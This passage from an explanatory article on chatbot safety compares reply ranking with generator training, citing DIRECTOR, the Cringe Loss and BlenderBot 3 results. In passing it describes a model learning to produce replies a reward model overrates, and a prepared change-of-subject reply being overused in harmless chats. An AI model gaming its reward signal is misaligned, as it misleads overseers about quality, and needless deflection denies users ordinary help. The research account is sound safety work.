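Arora and colleagues describe the judging classifier as independently trained, but according to their appendix the ranker was the same model. If that is right, and if the system always used the highest-scoring candidate, it would have chosen a reply that the judge classed as safe whenever the pool held one. The system failed on 25.4 percent of prompts, so the judge must have classed every candidate for those prompts as unsafe.

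The candidates came from beam search, which extends the few most probable partial replies at each step and often produces candidates that differ by only a few words. The unmodified generator gave an unsafe reply to 39.3 percent of the prompts. If ten candidates had each been unsafe at that rate independently, all ten would have been unsafe on fewer than one prompt in 10,000. In the red-teaming study, the system sampled the sixteen replies in each pool separately, so a pool was more likely to include one that took a different approach.

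Several other differences may have contributed. The red-teaming rankers had between 2.7 and 52 billion parameters, while the DIRECTOR ranker had 300 million. The red-teaming rankers were trained on people's attacks on a closely related model, whereas much of the DIRECTOR ranker's data consisted of Wikipedia comments and other remarks not written by chatbots. The red-teaming rankers were also tested in live conversations with human attackers, while the DIRECTOR ranker was tested using fixed prompts and a classifier.

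This is an interpretation, because no experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. But if the appendix is correct, the ranker already agreed perfectly with the judge, so a larger ranker or better labels could not have raised the 74.6 percent. They could only have made the chosen replies safer in ways the judge did not measure.

DIRECTOR's result does not show that ranking generally works less well than training the generator. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments with language models, best-of-20 was about as harmless as one training method but less well balanced than another.

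### A loss for bad examples

DIRECTOR requires a new output layer, which makes it awkward to add to an existing model. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, changed only the training loss. Good examples train the model in the usual way. For each token in a bad example, the method samples an alternative from the five tokens that the model considers most likely, leaving out the bad one. If the bad token has score s₋ and the alternative has score s₊, the loss is

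log(1 + exp(s₋ − s₊)).

This is the reward model's pairwise loss from earlier, applied to single tokens instead of whole replies. It lowers the bad token's score relative to the alternative's.

The method relies on the model to supply a sensible alternative. If the bad reply begins with "Yes" and the model's next choices are "Yeah", "Exactly" and "True", training will favour another way of agreeing. Adolphs and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating the process. After the first round of training, the model wrote new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labelled them, and the researchers added them to the data and trained the model again.

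On the toxic Wikipedia prompts, 94.5 percent of replies were safe after one round of training and 99.9 percent after repeated rounds. DIRECTOR reached 95.2 percent when the researchers retrained it. They copied the ranker's earlier figure of 74.6 percent.

The 99.9 percent is weak evidence of safety because the classifier that scored the replies had also labelled the training data for the second round. The researchers checked the results with Perspective API, a separate toxicity scorer. By that measure, DIRECTOR was safe 100 percent of the time and the repeated method 99.9 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for the unmodified model. Both methods clearly work on these prompts, but these results don't show that either is better.

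Some of the safe replies were odd. When a user wrote that he hated some people and hoped they would die, the trained model responded with sympathy and a question about hobbies that might take his mind off it.

The same paper includes a test with labels more like Viola's. Users of an earlier chatbot had marked its replies as good or bad for any reason. A ranker trained on these labels raised the overlap with human-written replies from 14.9 to 16.0 percent, and training the generator on them raised it to 17.8 percent. The test did not measure harm.

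### What general feedback did for safety

Meta then applied the method to conversations with the public. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used data from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to US adults in August 2022. Users could mark each reply with a thumbs up or down. Roughly 30 percent of users were hostile or tried to trick the bot. Crowdworkers judged 0.6 percent of the bot's replies inappropriate in ordinary conversations and 2.4 percent in hostile ones.

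The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether people would call a reply good or bad. Its training data combined users' reactions, crowdworkers' labels and several safety datasets. They used the reward model to label the bot's past replies as good or bad, then trained a three-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 on both kinds. In further experiments they added training aimed specifically at safety.

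| Training | Replies the reward model called good (%) | Safe in ordinary conversations (%) | Safe in the most hostile conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the new data | 83.3 | 98.2 | 64.2 |
| General good and bad labels | 90.4 | 97.8 | 59.8 |
| General labels, plus unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3 | 98.0 | 64.8 |
| General labels, plus one prepared safe reply | 39.7 | 100 | 99.4 |
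| General labels, plus varied safe replies | 87.7 | 100 | 99.4 |
| As above, with those replies marked bad in safe conversations | 90.4 | 100 | 99.6 |

The second row gives the closest test of Viola's claim in these experiments. Training on general labels made the replies better overall but no safer, even though the reward model had seen dedicated safety data. The fall from 64.2 to 59.8 percent could be chance, since the rounding of the figures suggests about 500 replies per level, but there is no sign of the improvement we would expect if the claim were true.

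Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The reward model's score reflects many qualities besides safety, and some of the replies it labelled good may have been unsafe. Both problems could also affect a ranker trained on general labels. But these labels were used to train a generator, and a ranker might have used them differently, so the result is evidence against Viola's claim but doesn't refute it.

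Adding unsafe replies as bad examples did not help either, and often made the model incoherent. The researchers think the model had learned what to avoid in sensitive conversations without learning what to say instead. Training worked once they added safe replies for it to imitate. When the only safe reply was a single prepared sentence, however, the model used it far too often, including in harmless conversations, and the reward model's approval fell to 39.7 percent.

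They solved this by inserting the subject of the conversation into several templates. After the remark about immigrants, for example, the model would learn to say that immigrants seemed a sensitive subject and suggest talking about something else. They also marked these replies as bad in safe conversations, which taught the model when not to use them.

The final figures of more than 99 percent are partly a result of how the test worked. The safety classifier that scored the replies had also identified the unsafe replies used in training, and it would almost always pass a prepared change of subject, even one that suited the user badly.

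### Turning the ranker's choices into training data

A team can combine the two methods by using a ranker to produce training data for the generator. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the generator writes N replies to each of many prompts, the ranker picks the best reply to each prompt, and the developers train the generator on the chosen replies. In best-of-N distillation, which has a more exact version of the same aim, the developers train the generator to give each reply with the same probability as best-of-N would. Users then get much of the benefit of ranking without waiting for N replies.

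Repeating the procedure compounds its effect. Let F be the chance that a fresh reply from the original generator scores no higher than some level. For the best of four replies, that chance is F⁴. If the retrained generator imitates best-of-4 perfectly, the chance for the best of four of its replies is (F⁴)⁴ = F¹⁶, the same as for the best of sixteen replies from the original generator. A third round is equivalent to choosing from sixty-four.

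The ranker's mistakes compound in the same way. In the earlier example with a blind spot, the original generator produced A, the polite agreement that the ranker overrates, 1 percent of the time. If each round of training imitated best-of-4 perfectly, this would rise to 3.9 percent after one round, 14.9 percent after two and 47.4 percent after three. The insult B would almost disappear, so a team that checked only for insults would conclude that the training had worked. After distillation, replacing the ranker would no longer remove the error, because the generator would have learned it.

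Training only on the winning replies also discards the information in the losing ones. Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters by training BlenderBot 3 on replies that the reward model classified as good, with and without the bad ones. The share of the resulting replies classified as good was 90.3 percent without the bad examples and 90.4 percent with them. Overlap with replies written by experts rose slightly more, from 16.6 to 17.5 percent. A second round, in which the reward model labelled the new model's replies, raised the share classified as good to 94.5 percent. Some of that increase may only reflect the model learning to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, rather than better replies.

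Cho and colleagues, who developed Viola, used a cruder method for two of their own generators, relying on ratings of whole conversations instead of a ranker's scores. They trained one on conversations that users had rated 4 or above or that had lasted more than 20 turns. They left out very short conversations, many of which had high ratings despite having fewer than five turns, and removed the prepared sentences. A harmful reply in a popular conversation still counts as a good example, as it does when rankers are trained on ratings of whole conversations.

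For the second generator, the team started with conversations that users had rated 1. They asked GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI, to write another reply for each of the bot's turns, and trained the generator on up to 20,000 lines of these replacements. This gave the generator alternatives to replies that may have failed, but the replacements were not always good. The ranker chose this generator's replies very few times in the semifinals. Those conversations had high ratings, but so few cases are only weak evidence that the method worked.

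### Costs

Ranking takes a lot of computation on every turn, whereas the heavy computation of training a generator happens only once. Ganguli and colleagues make this point when comparing reinforcement learning with choosing among 16 replies. Their ranked systems also needed twice as many parameters, because each ranker was as large as its generator. The largest pair had 104 billion parameters in total.

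Suppose, as an invented example, that a conversation has 500 tokens and each reply has 50. A retrained model processes 550 tokens per turn. A best-of-16 system processes 500 + 16 × 50 = 1,300 tokens in the generator and another 1,300 in the ranker, if each processes the conversation only once. That is 4.7 times as much computation for models of the same size. If retraining took as much computation as 10 million ordinary turns, the savings would make up for it after about 2.7 million turns. A bot with 20,000 turns a day would take more than four months to reach that number, but a widely used assistant might take less than a day.

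Ranking suits small systems and developers who are still changing their minds about what counts as harmful. They can train a small ranker on new labels and use it without retraining a large generator or checking that the generator still has its other abilities. Arora and colleagues saw such a loss in some experiments, where DIRECTOR became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Ranking also takes less compute when the candidates already exist, as in Viola's mixed pool. Generating sixteen replies from one model just to make it safer is much harder to justify if training can make it equally safe.

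### Trained generators with checks on their output

BlenderBot 3 used both kinds of protection. Its generator had learned from examples of safe replies, and a classifier checked each reply before the user saw it, replacing any it judged unsafe with a prepared one. Xu and colleagues kept the classifier as a second safeguard after improving the generator. In 2023, Meade and colleagues described the same combination as widespread, where developers train the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback and use filters to block the unsafe replies it still produces.

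The safety classifier also needs maintenance. When Meta retrained BlenderBot 3's classifier on labelled conversations with the public, its F1 score for detecting unsafe text in such conversations rose from 51 to 98 percent. The old classifier was running when Meta collected these conversations, so the unsafe replies in them were ones it had missed. The score fell from 86 to 79 percent on an older set of remarks that people had written to fool a classifier.

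A ranker has the same problem when developers retrain the generator whose replies it ranks. It has learned to reject the old generator's mistakes, and the new generator may make different ones. A team that uses both methods therefore has to collect and label new candidates after each round of training, especially from conversations where the old generator failed most often.
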